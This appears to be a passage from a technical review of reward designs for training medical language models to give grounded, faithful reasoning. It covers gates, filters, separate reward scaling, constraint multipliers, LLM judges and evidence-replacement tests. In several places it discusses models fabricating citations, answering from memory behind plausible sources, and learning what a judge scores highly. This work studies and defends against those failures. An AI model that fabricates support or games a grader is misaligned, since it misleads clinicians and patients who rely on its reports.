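Wrong, grounded: 0 + 0.2 + 0.425 − 0.0375 = 0.5875

Wrong, fabricated: 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.0125 = −0.0625

The mean is 0.5125 and the standard deviation is 0.675. The table gives the resulting advantages, along with those from three other rules. CRPO does not measure grounding, so its row uses structure instead. The "grounded" outputs earn the full 1.5 points for layout and cross-reference, and the "fabricated" ones earn none. If every output also earns full marks for consistency, the CRPO rewards are 12, 10.5, 2 and 0.5.

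| Rule | Correct, grounded | Correct, fabricated | Wrong, grounded | Wrong, fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CRPO | +1.14 | +0.84 | −0.84 | −1.14 |
| MedAgent-R1 without the gate | +1.38 | +0.29 | −0.29 | −1.38 |
| MedAgent-R1 | +1.59 | −0.85 | +0.11 | −0.85 |

In CRPO, Gu and colleagues give correctness a weight of 10, so it dominates, and a correct answer with no structure still gets strong encouragement. MedAgent-R1 without the gate penalizes fabrication more heavily, but the correct but fabricated output still has a positive advantage. Adding the gate makes that advantage negative and ranks the wrong but grounded output higher.

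A sum could produce the same order in this group, but only with a faithfulness weight above about 0.76. With the gate, a weight of 0.02 is enough.

Whether this order is right depends on who reads the output. A physician who checks the sources has a fair chance of noticing that well-supported claims don't lead to the recommended drug. An invented trial result could mislead that physician about later patients too. A patient who follows the advice without checking it is better off with the correct drug, even if the citation is bad.

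### The evidence for the gate

Chen and colleagues removed the gate from MedAgent-R1 and kept everything else, including the −0.5 faithfulness score for a summary with an unsupported claim. The fabrication rate rose from 4.7% to 12.8%, and F1 against the physicians' lists of expected claims fell from 82.6 to 74.2. Accuracy barely changed (75.1% and 75.0%). When they also removed the faithfulness term, the fabrication rate was 28.5% and F1 was 61.3. The faithfulness term therefore accounts for more of the improvement than the gate does, at least when the gate is added second. They did not test the gate without the faithfulness term.

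In the worked group, the correct but fabricated output has an advantage of +0.29, so training still reinforces it, though less than the grounded one. This may explain why the ungated version still fabricates.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the gate helps by widening the reward gap between faithful and unfaithful outputs, which gives GRPO a clearer signal. This is only partly convincing, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels most of the widening. The gate's effect on the order of the outputs seems more important.

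Summaries that fail the gate's check all get the same reward whether their answers are right or wrong, so the model can't learn from them which answer was right. This matters little if most groups contain some summaries that pass. After supervised training, 16.5% of the model's claims were fabricated. If errors were independent, about 58% of three-claim summaries would pass, and almost every group of eight would contain at least one that did. If half the claims were fabricated, only one summary in eight would pass, and about a third of groups would have no passing summaries. A gate is therefore much easier to use after a cold start has taught the model to cite properly.

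### Choosing the faithfulness weight

Chen and colleagues also varied the weight on faithfulness. The last column of the table below gives the advantage of the wrong but grounded output in the worked group at each weight. That column is not from their experiment.

| Faithfulness weight | Accuracy (%) | F1 against physicians' lists | Advantage if wrong but grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (gate also off) | 74.6 | 58.7 | −1.00 |
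| 0.1 | 74.7 | 65.3 | −0.42 |
| 0.2 | 74.9 | 72.4 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 75.1 | 82.6 | +0.11 |
| 0.8 | 74.7 | 85.5 | +0.32 |
| 1.0 | 74.1 | 86.2 | +0.42 |

At a weight of 1.0, the setting that led to hedging, accuracy fell by roughly twice the usual variation between training runs. The average of GPT-5.5's five quality scales also fell, from 4.38 at a weight of 0.5 to 4.15 at 1.0. Accuracy may be falling partly because training encourages well-supported wrong answers more as the weight rises, as the last column shows.

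The result at 0.1 is harder to explain. The gate was on, so a correct answer with a fabricated claim earned no accuracy credit. Yet F1 was about the same as before reinforcement learning (65.1) and well below the 74.2 reached with a weight of 0.5 and no gate. The search penalty may be part of the reason. At a weight of 0.1, raising the average entailment score by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the reward, less than the 0.0125 penalty for an extra search. At 0.5, the same improvement adds 0.05. A model that searches less will find fewer of the claims on the physicians' lists. Chen and colleagues give no fabrication rates for the different weights, so it is unclear whether the gate kept fabrication low even at 0.1.

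### Filtering instead of penalizing

A filter removes a suspect output from the update instead of lowering its reward. ProFIL zeroes both the reward and the advantage for reasoning that the model writes after settling on its answer. Parekh and Goyal did not use this filter to detect fabrication, but it could work with an entailment check.

In the example group, such a filter would flag the two fabricated outputs. With a reward only for correct answers, the rewards would become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct, grounded output would get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong, grounded one −0.58. Both fabricated outputs would get an advantage of zero, so training would not directly discourage fabrication. If the filter zeroed only their rewards, not their advantages, both would also get −0.58.

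A filter does less harm than a gate when the detector is wrong. If MedAgent-R1's entailment model mistakenly rejects one claim in the correct, grounded output, the gate makes training discourage an output it should strongly encourage. A filter would only leave that output unused. Filters are therefore more suitable for checks that often raise false alarms, and gates for checks that rarely do.

Even a forgiving filter can remove too many good examples. ProFIL's final model was less accurate than the one trained by ordinary GRPO on the programming problems, where Parekh and Goyal set a stricter threshold for flagging outputs (0.2) than on the other tasks (0.5). They did not report a run on the same problems at 0.5, so we don't know how much of the accuracy gap came from the threshold. The filter is also fairly fast, taking about 319 milliseconds to score one programming output, compared with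 about 533 for a comparable training step on it.

### When every answer is correct

A reward's stated weight can differ greatly from its actual influence. In Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the influence of one reward within a summed GRPO reward is:

effective weight = stated weight × (standard deviation of that reward in the group / standard deviation of the total)

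In the mixed group above, CRPO's accuracy term has an effective weight of 0.99 and its structure bonus has an effective weight of 0.15. If all four outputs are instead correct, and two have the full structure and two have none, the rewards are 12, 12, 10.5 and 10.5. Their standard deviation is 0.75, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Accuracy no longer varies, so its effective weight falls to zero, and the structure bonus's rises to 1, the same weight that correctness has under an outcome-only reward.

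This can be useful because the model can keep improving its reasoning on questions where an outcome-only reward gives no signal. But GRPO also amplifies trivial differences. If all four outputs are correct and fully structured, but two have 98% effective tokens and two have 96%, CRPO's consistency term differs by only 0.01, yet the advantages are still +1 and −1. A difference that small could come from a single foreign word or a few stray symbols.

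An obvious remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The all-correct CRPO group would then have advantages of ±0.75, compared with ±5.75 for the best and worst outputs in the mixed group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this change on a 1.5B model learning to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Without the division, the model never learned the format: 0% of its outputs were valid, compared with 76.3% under ordinary GRPO. Other developers have used the change successfully with different rewards, so the failure may be specific to this task, but it shows that the division also keeps larger rewards from outweighing small ones.

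### Scaling each reward separately

The method that Liu and colleagues propose is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO. It computes an advantage for each reward separately within the group and then adds them:

A = w₁ × accuracy advantage + w₂ × grounding advantage

A final step rescales the totals across the whole batch of questions, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

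Summing the rewards before scaling them can hide differences between outputs. For example, two outputs might each be scored 0 or 1 for accuracy and 0 or 1 for grounding. If one output fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the second output passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and +1. With separate scaling and equal weights, the advantages before the batch step are −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second, so an output that is both correct and grounded is reinforced more strongly than one that is only correct.

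In the worked group of four, giving accuracy a weight of 1 and grounding a weight of w leads to these advantages:

Correct, grounded: 1 + w

Correct, fabricated: 1 − w

Wrong, grounded: −1 + w

Wrong, fabricated: −1 − w

A developer can tell from w which error earns more reward. A correct but fabricated output earns more than a wrong but grounded one if w is below 1, and less if w is above 1. If all four answers to a question are correct and two are grounded, the grounded answers have an advantage of +w and the others −w. With w = 0.15, these advantages stay small on questions that the model always gets right.

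The weights have to come after the scaling. If a developer multiplied the accuracy reward by CRPO's factor of 10 before scaling it, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the factor.

Separate scaling doesn't resolve every tie. Liu and colleagues give the example of three outputs that each have a total reward of 1, because two pass only the first test and the third passes only the second. With equal weights, GDPO doesn't distinguish these outputs, although the paper says it would, because the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and add up to zero. The training signal favors one kind of error over the other only if the weights differ.

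The method can also amplify noise. If the average entailment scores in a group are 0.93, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.95, the faithfulness advantages before weighting are −1, −1, +1 and +1. They would be the same if the two lower scores were 0.2. An entailment model's scores are unlikely to be reliable to within 0.02. Rounding the scores or using a pass mark would reduce this problem.

In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% valid formatting over five runs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a 7B model on the AIME mathematics competition, it raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.1% and cut the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 0.2%. The gains in *GDPO* concern correctness, formatting, length and software bugs, so they are only indirect evidence for faithfulness rewards. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses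 GDPO to train a search agent with several rewards. FaithMed also scales its outcome and process advantages separately.

### Easy rewards and the direction of a gate

Separate scaling doesn't stop a model from optimizing the easiest reward first. In the mathematics experiments by Liu and colleagues, a 1.5B model learned within about 100 steps to keep its answers short, and its accuracy fell during that time. On a 7B model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. The model's control of length clearly loosened only at 0.25.

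A gate that gave the 7B model the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, the model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although 12.3% of answers were then too long. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of answers were too long.

The easier reward should depend on the harder one. For a small model on difficult exam questions, the right layout is easier to produce than the right answer, so a structure bonus should probably depend on correctness. CRPO, however, also gives the bonus to wrong answers. For a model that already has a good deal of medical knowledge, the right answer may be easier to produce than a fully supported summary. MedAgent-R1's gate suits such a model because it makes credit for accuracy depend on support.

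### Setting a minimum instead of a weight

In constrained optimization, the developer sets minimum standards instead of weights. For example, the developer might ask for the highest accuracy possible while at least 95% of outputs have reasoning that agrees with the answer. The algorithm then adjusts the weight on agreement, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training.

Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, used this approach to train models to answer questions about the positions of objects in images. They measured grounding, the share of sentences that describe the image accurately, and consistency, whether the written reasoning leads to the stated answer. Consistency is weaker than causal faithfulness, because reasoning can agree with an answer without having produced it. But inconsistent reasoning is a poor guide to how the model decided, as in one of their examples,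 where the reasoning argues for "lamp" and the model then answers "box".

The multiplier for each standard changes after every batch:

new multiplier = old multiplier + 0.05 × (required score − batch average)

Each standard's multiplier starts at 1 and must stay between 0 and 5. If the required consistency is 0.95 and a batch averages 0.75, the multiplier rises by 0.01. At that rate, it would take 100 batches to double from its starting value. If the average reaches 0.97, the multiplier falls by 0.001. The algorithm multiplies each standard's separately scaled advantage by its multiplier and adds the result to the task advantage.

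The batch averages for consistency and sentence accuracy include only correct answers. Otherwise the model could meet both standards by giving wrong answers with consistent, accurate reasoning. MedAgent-R1's reward can reinforce such answers. In the worked group, the wrong but grounded output has a positive advantage, and when all the attempts at a question are wrong, the best-supported answer gets an even larger advantage.

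Kancheti and colleagues compared several rules on a 7B model. The second column gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, and the third gives the share of outputs whose reasoning contradicted the answer.

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Inconsistent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| Sum | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Gate | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Separate scaling, fixed multipliers | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| Separate scaling, adaptive multipliers | 67.2 | 1.7 |

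With the task reward alone, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1% during training, while inconsistency rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. Every other rule reduced inconsistency, and the two with separate scaling also improved accuracy. Most of the benefit came from separate scaling. Adaptive multipliers added less than one percentage point of accuracy and left slightly more inconsistency than fixed ones.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of how the rewards were combined, because the full method rewarded accurate sentences as well as the consistency and object-location scores used in the sum and the gate. But a version with separate scaling and only the consistency reward reached 66.2% accuracy and 0.5% inconsistency, so the extra reward can't explain the whole difference. GPT-5.4 judged the final outputs and a different model supplied the training rewards, which makes it less likely that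 the models had only learned to produce outputs that one judge scores highly.

The gate tested by Kancheti and colleagues differs from MedAgent-R1's, which may explain why it did poorly while removing MedAgent-R1's gate nearly tripled fabrication. MedAgent-R1 combines its gate with a separate faithfulness term and a penalty, so its reward still distinguishes grounded from fabricated outputs when the answer is wrong. In the gate tested by Kancheti and colleagues, consistency appears only as a multiplier on accuracy, so a correct but inconsistent output and a wrong but consistent one both earn nothing from that part of the reward. Their "sum" also includes this product, alongside a separate accuracy term, which makes it a partial gate. These experiments do not settle whether gates are better than sums in general.

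Girgis and colleagues explain why constrained training needs separate scaling. If the algorithm sums the rewards before scaling them, raising one reward's multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the total, and with it the effective weight of every other reward. Enforcing one standard can then weaken another. In their tests on a simple grid game, simulated driving and mathematics, scaling each reward before summing enforced the standards more reliably. They express each standard as a maximum rate of violations, such as 1% of episodes. A hospital could probably choose a tolerable rate of unsupported summaries more easily than a weight of 0.5 or 0.8.

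Setting a minimum of this kind does not guarantee that the model will meet it. Kancheti and colleagues required 95% of the visual claims in correct answers to be accurate, but the final model scored 86.0% on new benchmark questions. This was still a large improvement on the 72.7% from task-only training, and part of the shortfall may be because the training judge was more lenient than GPT-5.4. An average across a batch also allows some outputs to fail badly if the others do well. MedAgent-R1 is stricter for the individual patient because it requires every claim to pass.

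### GRPO and direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. This avoids combining numerical rewards during training, but someone must first weigh correctness against support when choosing the preferred response, for example when one answer is correct but contains a fabricated claim and the other is wrong but well supported.

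In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (December 2025), Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou compared the two methods on school mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and tested them on 200 GSM8K questions. For GRPO, each model wrote four responses per question and earned rewards for format, partial format, the correct answer and valid numbers. DPO used about 1,200 preference pairs.

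| Model size | DPO accuracy (%) | GRPO accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.5 | 25.0 |
| 3B | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| 7B | 43.5 | 72.0 |
| 14B | 74.0 | 75.5 |

At 14B, GRPO and DPO differ in accuracy by only three questions, but GRPO did better on both measures that Mohammadi and colleagues call faithfulness. GRPO's reasoning scored 0.491 for agreement with the reference explanation, as measured by an entailment model, and DPO's scored 0.314. For coherence and correctness, as rated by an LLM judge, GRPO scored 0.748 and DPO 0.576. The researchers conclude that GRPO is more promising for faithful reasoning in larger models, while DPO is steadier in small ones.

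The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The paper defines faithfulness in the causal sense, but neither measure tests whether the reasoning produced the answer. The entailment score also seems to track something other than good reasoning. DPO's score was almost identical at 1.5B and 14B (0.313 and 0.314), although accuracy more than doubled. GRPO's score was 0.476 at 1.5B, where the model answered only a quarter of the questions correctly. The score may partly reflect the layout each method taught the model.

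The collapse at 3B suggests that the training settings suited some model sizes poorly, as the researchers acknowledge. DPO and GRPO also used different training data, and DPO trained for three epochs while GRPO trained for one. Without scores for the untrained models, it is unclear whether either method improved the reasoning. None of the GRPO rewards measured faithfulness, so the experiment cannot show how DPO would compare with GRPO using a gate or a separately scaled grounding reward. A fairer test would use the same entailment check to choose the DPO pairs and compute the GRPO reward.

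## Testing whether the measured gains are real

Most of the improvements described so far are increases in a score that one language model gave another. Such a score can rise because the reasoning got better, because the model learned what the scorer accepts, or because any further training would have raised it. To tell these causes apart, a study needs a control trained from the same starting model but rewarded only for correct answers. It also needs an evaluator that did not supply the reward and whose scores agree with experts' judgments. The study should report each quality of the reasoning separately and check that the model's behavior changed along with its wording.

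The table compares three medical studies by these standards.

| Standard | MedAgent-R1 | FaithMed | Clinical-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only control | Yes | For accuracy, not for reasoning scores | Yes, with a simple format reward |
| Evaluator separate from the reward | Yes | Second judge, but the same criteria | Yes |
| Expert checks | 300 claims and 200 rated examples | Clinicians' notes on selected cases | None |
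| Qualities reported separately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test of changed behavior | Replaced the evidence | Accuracy only | Accuracy only |

FaithMed's reasoning scores are the hardest to interpret because Zhang and colleagues trained and graded the model on the same criteria. Gu and colleagues avoided that problem with Clinical-R1 but relied entirely on counts made by language models. Chen and colleagues come closest to meeting all five standards with MedAgent-R1, so most of this section examines their evidence.

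### How an average can hide a loss of support

The table gives GPT-5.5's ratings of the 7B models on all five of its quality scales, each from 0 to 5.

| Scale | Supervised only | Outcome-only reward | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | 4.18 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| Internal consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | 4.42 |
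| Avoiding overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | 4.40 |
| Average | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |

Outcome-only training raised scores on three scales by a total of 1.68 points and lowered the other two by a total of 0.53, so the average rose. Giving factual support extra weight would have made the average fall only if that scale made up more than about 48% of it, with the other four weighted equally.

The average can also rank models in the wrong order, which could lead a hospital to choose the one with less trustworthy citations. The outcome-only model averaged 3.65, higher than the 3.52 for Self-RAG, a method that trains a model to decide when to retrieve documents, even though the outcome-only model fabricated more than twice as large a share of its claims.

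### Checking the judge against physicians

The two physicians who checked GPT-5.5 agreed with it on 91.3% of claims, but raw agreement can be misleading when most claims are of one kind. If 95% of claims have support, a judge that accepts everything will agree with a perfect expert 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

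The judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0. GPT-5.5's kappa was 0.82, close to the 0.87 between the two physicians.

The physicians judged 29.9% of the outcome-only model's claims unsupported and 5.2% of the full model's. These rates are very close to GPT-5.5's, which is odd because Chen and colleagues deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had called fabricated. The rates also don't fit the reported agreement. Agreement of 91.3% with a kappa of 0.82 implies that roughly 40% of the sampled claims were unsupported, but the two rates average less than 18%. Chen and colleagues may have adjusted the rates to match the full set of claims, although they say the rates describe the sample. The gap between the models is large enough that the full model probably still has the lower rate.

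The physicians did not check the supervised model's claims, but Gemini-3.1 Pro did. It found a rise from 17.2% to 32.5% under outcome-only training, almost the same as GPT-5.5 had found. The two judges agreed on 89.8% of 200 individual claims.

Three physicians also rated whole outputs on 200 examples, without knowing which model had written each one. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the full model an average of 4.32 for its use of evidence and the outcome-only model 2.87. This is probably the best evidence that clinicians can see the gain, since it does not depend on a language model's judgment.

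The three physicians who judged the outputs had also written the lists of claims that a good summary should contain, so they may have favored outputs that resembled their lists. They could also have recognized the outcome-only model fairly easily by its missing citations, even if the models' names were hidden. The physicians also rated clinical accuracy and safety, but Chen and colleagues report only how well the physicians agreed on these, not the scores.

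### How reliable judges are elsewhere

In other studies, LLM judges can match experts closely on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians on 93.1% of the answers (kappa 0.852). *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95.4% agreement between GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators on 3,864 rubric items, all from one model's responses. Checking whether a cited passage supports a claim is a similarly narrow task, so GPT-5.5's high agreement in the MedAgent-R1 study is plausible.

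Judges do less well on broader questions of clinical reasoning. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) compared eight language models with physicians on five grading tasks. They gave each model the published rubric and compared its agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks. On one set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, physicians agreed with one another 67% of the time. Gemini-3.1-Pro agreed with them 68% of the time, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed only about 30% of the time. These three judges' average scores for the same responses differed by up to 17 percentage points.

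No judge was consistently strict or lenient. Claude gave lower scores than physicians on one set of cases and higher scores on another. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and subtract it on the next. Further training on physicians' scores helped more reliably than better prompts. Using examples from 2 to 46 cases per task, Buckley and colleagues raised a 32B model's agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 points.

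Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient can also depend on what it is grading. GPT-5.5 was stricter than physicians about whether a source supported a claim. But in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), it was more lenient than the stricter clinician about whether a response handled uncertainty properly. By that clinician's standard, it wrongly accepted 16 of the 50 items and wrongly rejected 1. Three other judges were also too lenient, so combining several judges would not have removed the bias.

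*AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion. It cites a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. By this standard, Chen and colleagues have validated GPT-5.5 for checking citations and matching claims. They also have some evidence for its factual support scores, which correlated at 0.84 with the physicians' ratings of evidence use, but they have not validated its safety scores.

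A study can also make its judge look much better by counting agreement with any one expert instead of with the majority. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

Even judging whether a passage supports a claim can become unreliable when the type of text changes. In *MedRAGChecker* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labeled the same pairs of claims and evidence. They agreed on 96.2% of claims for PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, but on only 32.1% for MedRedQA, which collects health questions posted on Reddit. Chen and colleagues' grounding test took a quarter of its questions from PubMedQA and the rest from exams, so their judge may be much less dependable on the messy questions that patients ask.

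### How reliable entailment models are

Entailment models have the same problem, but worse. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection* (2025), a large general-purpose DeBERTa was 89% accurate on 100 hand-labeled pairs of medical answers, and the smallest version was 79% accurate. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) ran four entailment models on the same machine-written biomedical evidence and got average entailment scores from 0.076 to 0.672. The lowest came from a model trained on general text, which rated most of the evidence as neutral, and the highest came from one trained on medical text. A pass mark such as MedAgent-R1's 0.7 can therefore be much stricter with one model than with another.

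The most worrying result for a grounding reward comes from *Faithful by Design* (2026), which found that entailment scores for summaries of clinical trials had almost no correlation with annotators' ratings of unsupported claims (−0.058). A made-up claim that was medically plausible and contradicted nothing in the trial record received a normal score. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) notes that entailment models also become less accurate when the evidence covers several sentences or a whole document.

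MedAgent-R1's reward avoids some of this by checking one sentence at a time, and separate evaluations by GPT-5.5, Gemini and physicians all showed that fabrication fell, without using the entailment model. Another developer who used the method with a different entailment model and different documents would need to repeat those evaluations.

### Replacing the evidence

A model could learn to write well-cited summaries while still taking its answers from memory. To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced every search result with one retrieved for a different question, keeping the format and number of results the same. In a further test, they replaced each result with a message saying the search had found nothing relevant. The table shows accuracy in percent.

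| Training | Normal results | Irrelevant results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Outcome-only reward | 74.6 | 69.4 | 67.8 |
| Full reward | 75.1 | 58.5 | 54.6 |

When the retrieved results were irrelevant, accuracy fell by 16.6 points for the model trained with the full reward and by 5.2 points for the model rewarded only for outcomes. If the full reward had changed only the wording, the full-reward model would have kept most of its accuracy, as the outcome-only model did. The full-reward model's answers therefore seem to depend much more on what it retrieves.

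The exact size of each fall in accuracy is uncertain. Chen and colleagues describe a test on 800 questions, but the accuracies they report with normal results are identical to their averages over the complete benchmarks, and the 800 questions may be easier or harder than the rest. This does not affect the comparison between models given irrelevant results, where the outcome-only model scored 10.9 points higher.

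The test shows that the retrieved evidence as a whole affects the answer, but not that the particular claims in the summary do, so it is only partial evidence of causal faithfulness. Chen and colleagues say that their reward can enforce grounding but not causal faithfulness. A more specific test would be to change a single fact in one source, such as the kidney function cutoff in the diabetes case, and check whether the recommendation changes.

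Greater reliance on evidence also makes the full model more vulnerable when retrieval fails. When searches found nothing, it got about 45% of questions wrong, compared with about 32% for the outcome-only model. Its half-point lead with normal search results would disappear if 5% of questions returned irrelevant documents. A hospital running such a model on an incomplete set of guidelines could easily exceed that rate.

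How dangerous this is depends on what the model does when it has no useful evidence. Its instructions are to state when evidence is insufficient. If many of its wrong answers were such statements, the fall in accuracy would be much less alarming, and might even be desirable. But the test has no separate category for declining to answer, and when a program can't find a clear choice in the output, GPT-5.5 assigns the closest option. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the model stated that it lacked evidence, or how many claims it fabricated after the replacement.

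They also did not test evidence that is relevant but wrong, such as an outdated guideline for the right disease. This is harder to recognize as useless than a document about an unrelated disease, and a model trained to follow its sources may be more likely to repeat the guideline's errors than one that answers from memory.

### The HealthBench safety result

Chen and colleagues' main evidence of a practical benefit is that the full model scored 13.2 points higher than the outcome-only model on HealthBench safety (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 15.9). Outcome-only training had raised the safety score by only 0.8 points over the supervised model, which could be chance. Chen and colleagues call the 13.2-point difference their primary planned comparison, so they are less likely to have picked it out of many results afterwards.

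However, they used only a fifth of the benchmark's conversations, let the models search for evidence, and did not use the official scoring. GPT-4o scored 70.2 overall in their setup, compared with about 32 on the official benchmark, so the scores are useful only for comparing models within the study.

A more basic problem is that their rubric has no item for safety or comprehensiveness. If GPT-5.5 treated unsupported or overconfident advice as unsafe, the safety score would partly measure grounding again, so the safety gain would not be a separate benefit.

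HealthBench's consensus criteria would be a better test because they can reveal a missed emergency referral that a coverage score hides. Chen and colleagues print three of the full model's answers, including one that refers a man with new chest pain to an emergency department, and physicians gave all three full marks for safety. But three examples, with no outcome-only answers for comparison, are little evidence about the average patient.

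### Whether better explanations help clinicians

The case for grounded reasoning assumes that clinicians will use it to catch mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases with images. One group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

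Step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists most. Those who received it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their data on errors do not clearly support that conclusion. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning adopted it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the standard output adopted wrong diagnoses 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief explanation was correct. The step-by-step diagnoses were also right more often (80% of cases compared with 75%), which may account for some of the benefit. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning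 had no significant effect. But the step-by-step and standard groups each saw only four or five wrong diagnoses, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in how well radiologists caught errors.

The list of possible diagnoses did worse. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63.3% to 80.0% of the time. Experts consider a list of alternatives part of a complete answer, so completeness may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

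Across the formats, whether an explanation was correct had little effect on whether radiologists followed the diagnosis. If that holds more widely, a fabricated justification is about as persuasive as a sound one. This strengthens the case for preventing fabrication in training, because clinicians may not notice it. It also makes it less likely that better grounding alone will help them reject wrong answers.

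Experience only partly protects readers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, by Dratsch and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures may not apply to a real system.

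Citations could reduce this over-reliance by making claims easier to check. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. But it also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. MedAgent-R1's citations could have either effect. The model still answers about a quarter of exam questions wrong, and its wrong answers may now contain claims that pass every citation check. A physician who opens the sources may still catch the error, but one who takes the citations as a sign of reliability would be worse off than if missing citations had given a reason for doubt.

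A direct test would give clinicians outputs from the outcome-only and full models on the same cases, including cases where both models are wrong, and count how many errors the clinicians catch. None of the user studies described here compares models trained with different rewards. Even good output may not help clinicians. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own.

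### Larger models, longer records and patients

None of the three studies trained a model larger than 14B, and Chen and colleagues say that behavior at 70B and above remains untested. The results could be better or worse at the scale of the best commercial systems. A larger model contains more medical knowledge, so it can more often answer from memory and add citations afterwards. Chen and colleagues expect this problem to be worst where a model's knowledge is strong, and milder for rare diseases and new drug interactions, where it has to read its sources. But a larger model may also be better at using its sources.

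All three studies used short questions. A real patient's record can run to hundreds of pages, with notes that contradict one another and findings that change over the years. Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both acknowledge that their benchmarks leave out such records. MedAgent-R1's entailment model reads at most 512 tokens of evidence at a time, so it would be a poor check on a claim that depends on notes from several visits.

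Longer cases won't necessarily solve this if a model can guess the answer early. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of published diagnostic cases, and its list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one 42% of the time. They suggest that existing rubrics may reward good guesses over clinical reasoning. A useful test of long records would need cases where a detail deep in the record changes the right answer.

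Chen and colleagues tested their model on 100 new questions that physicians wrote about guideline updates from 2025. It answered 73.0% correctly, close to its usual score, so memorized test questions probably don't explain its accuracy. They don't report the model's fabrication rate on these questions or any result for the outcome-only model on them.

None of the three studies measured what happened to patients. To do that, a trial would have to follow clinicians who use models trained with different rewards, and record the treatments they choose, the errors they catch and the harm caused by the errors they miss.
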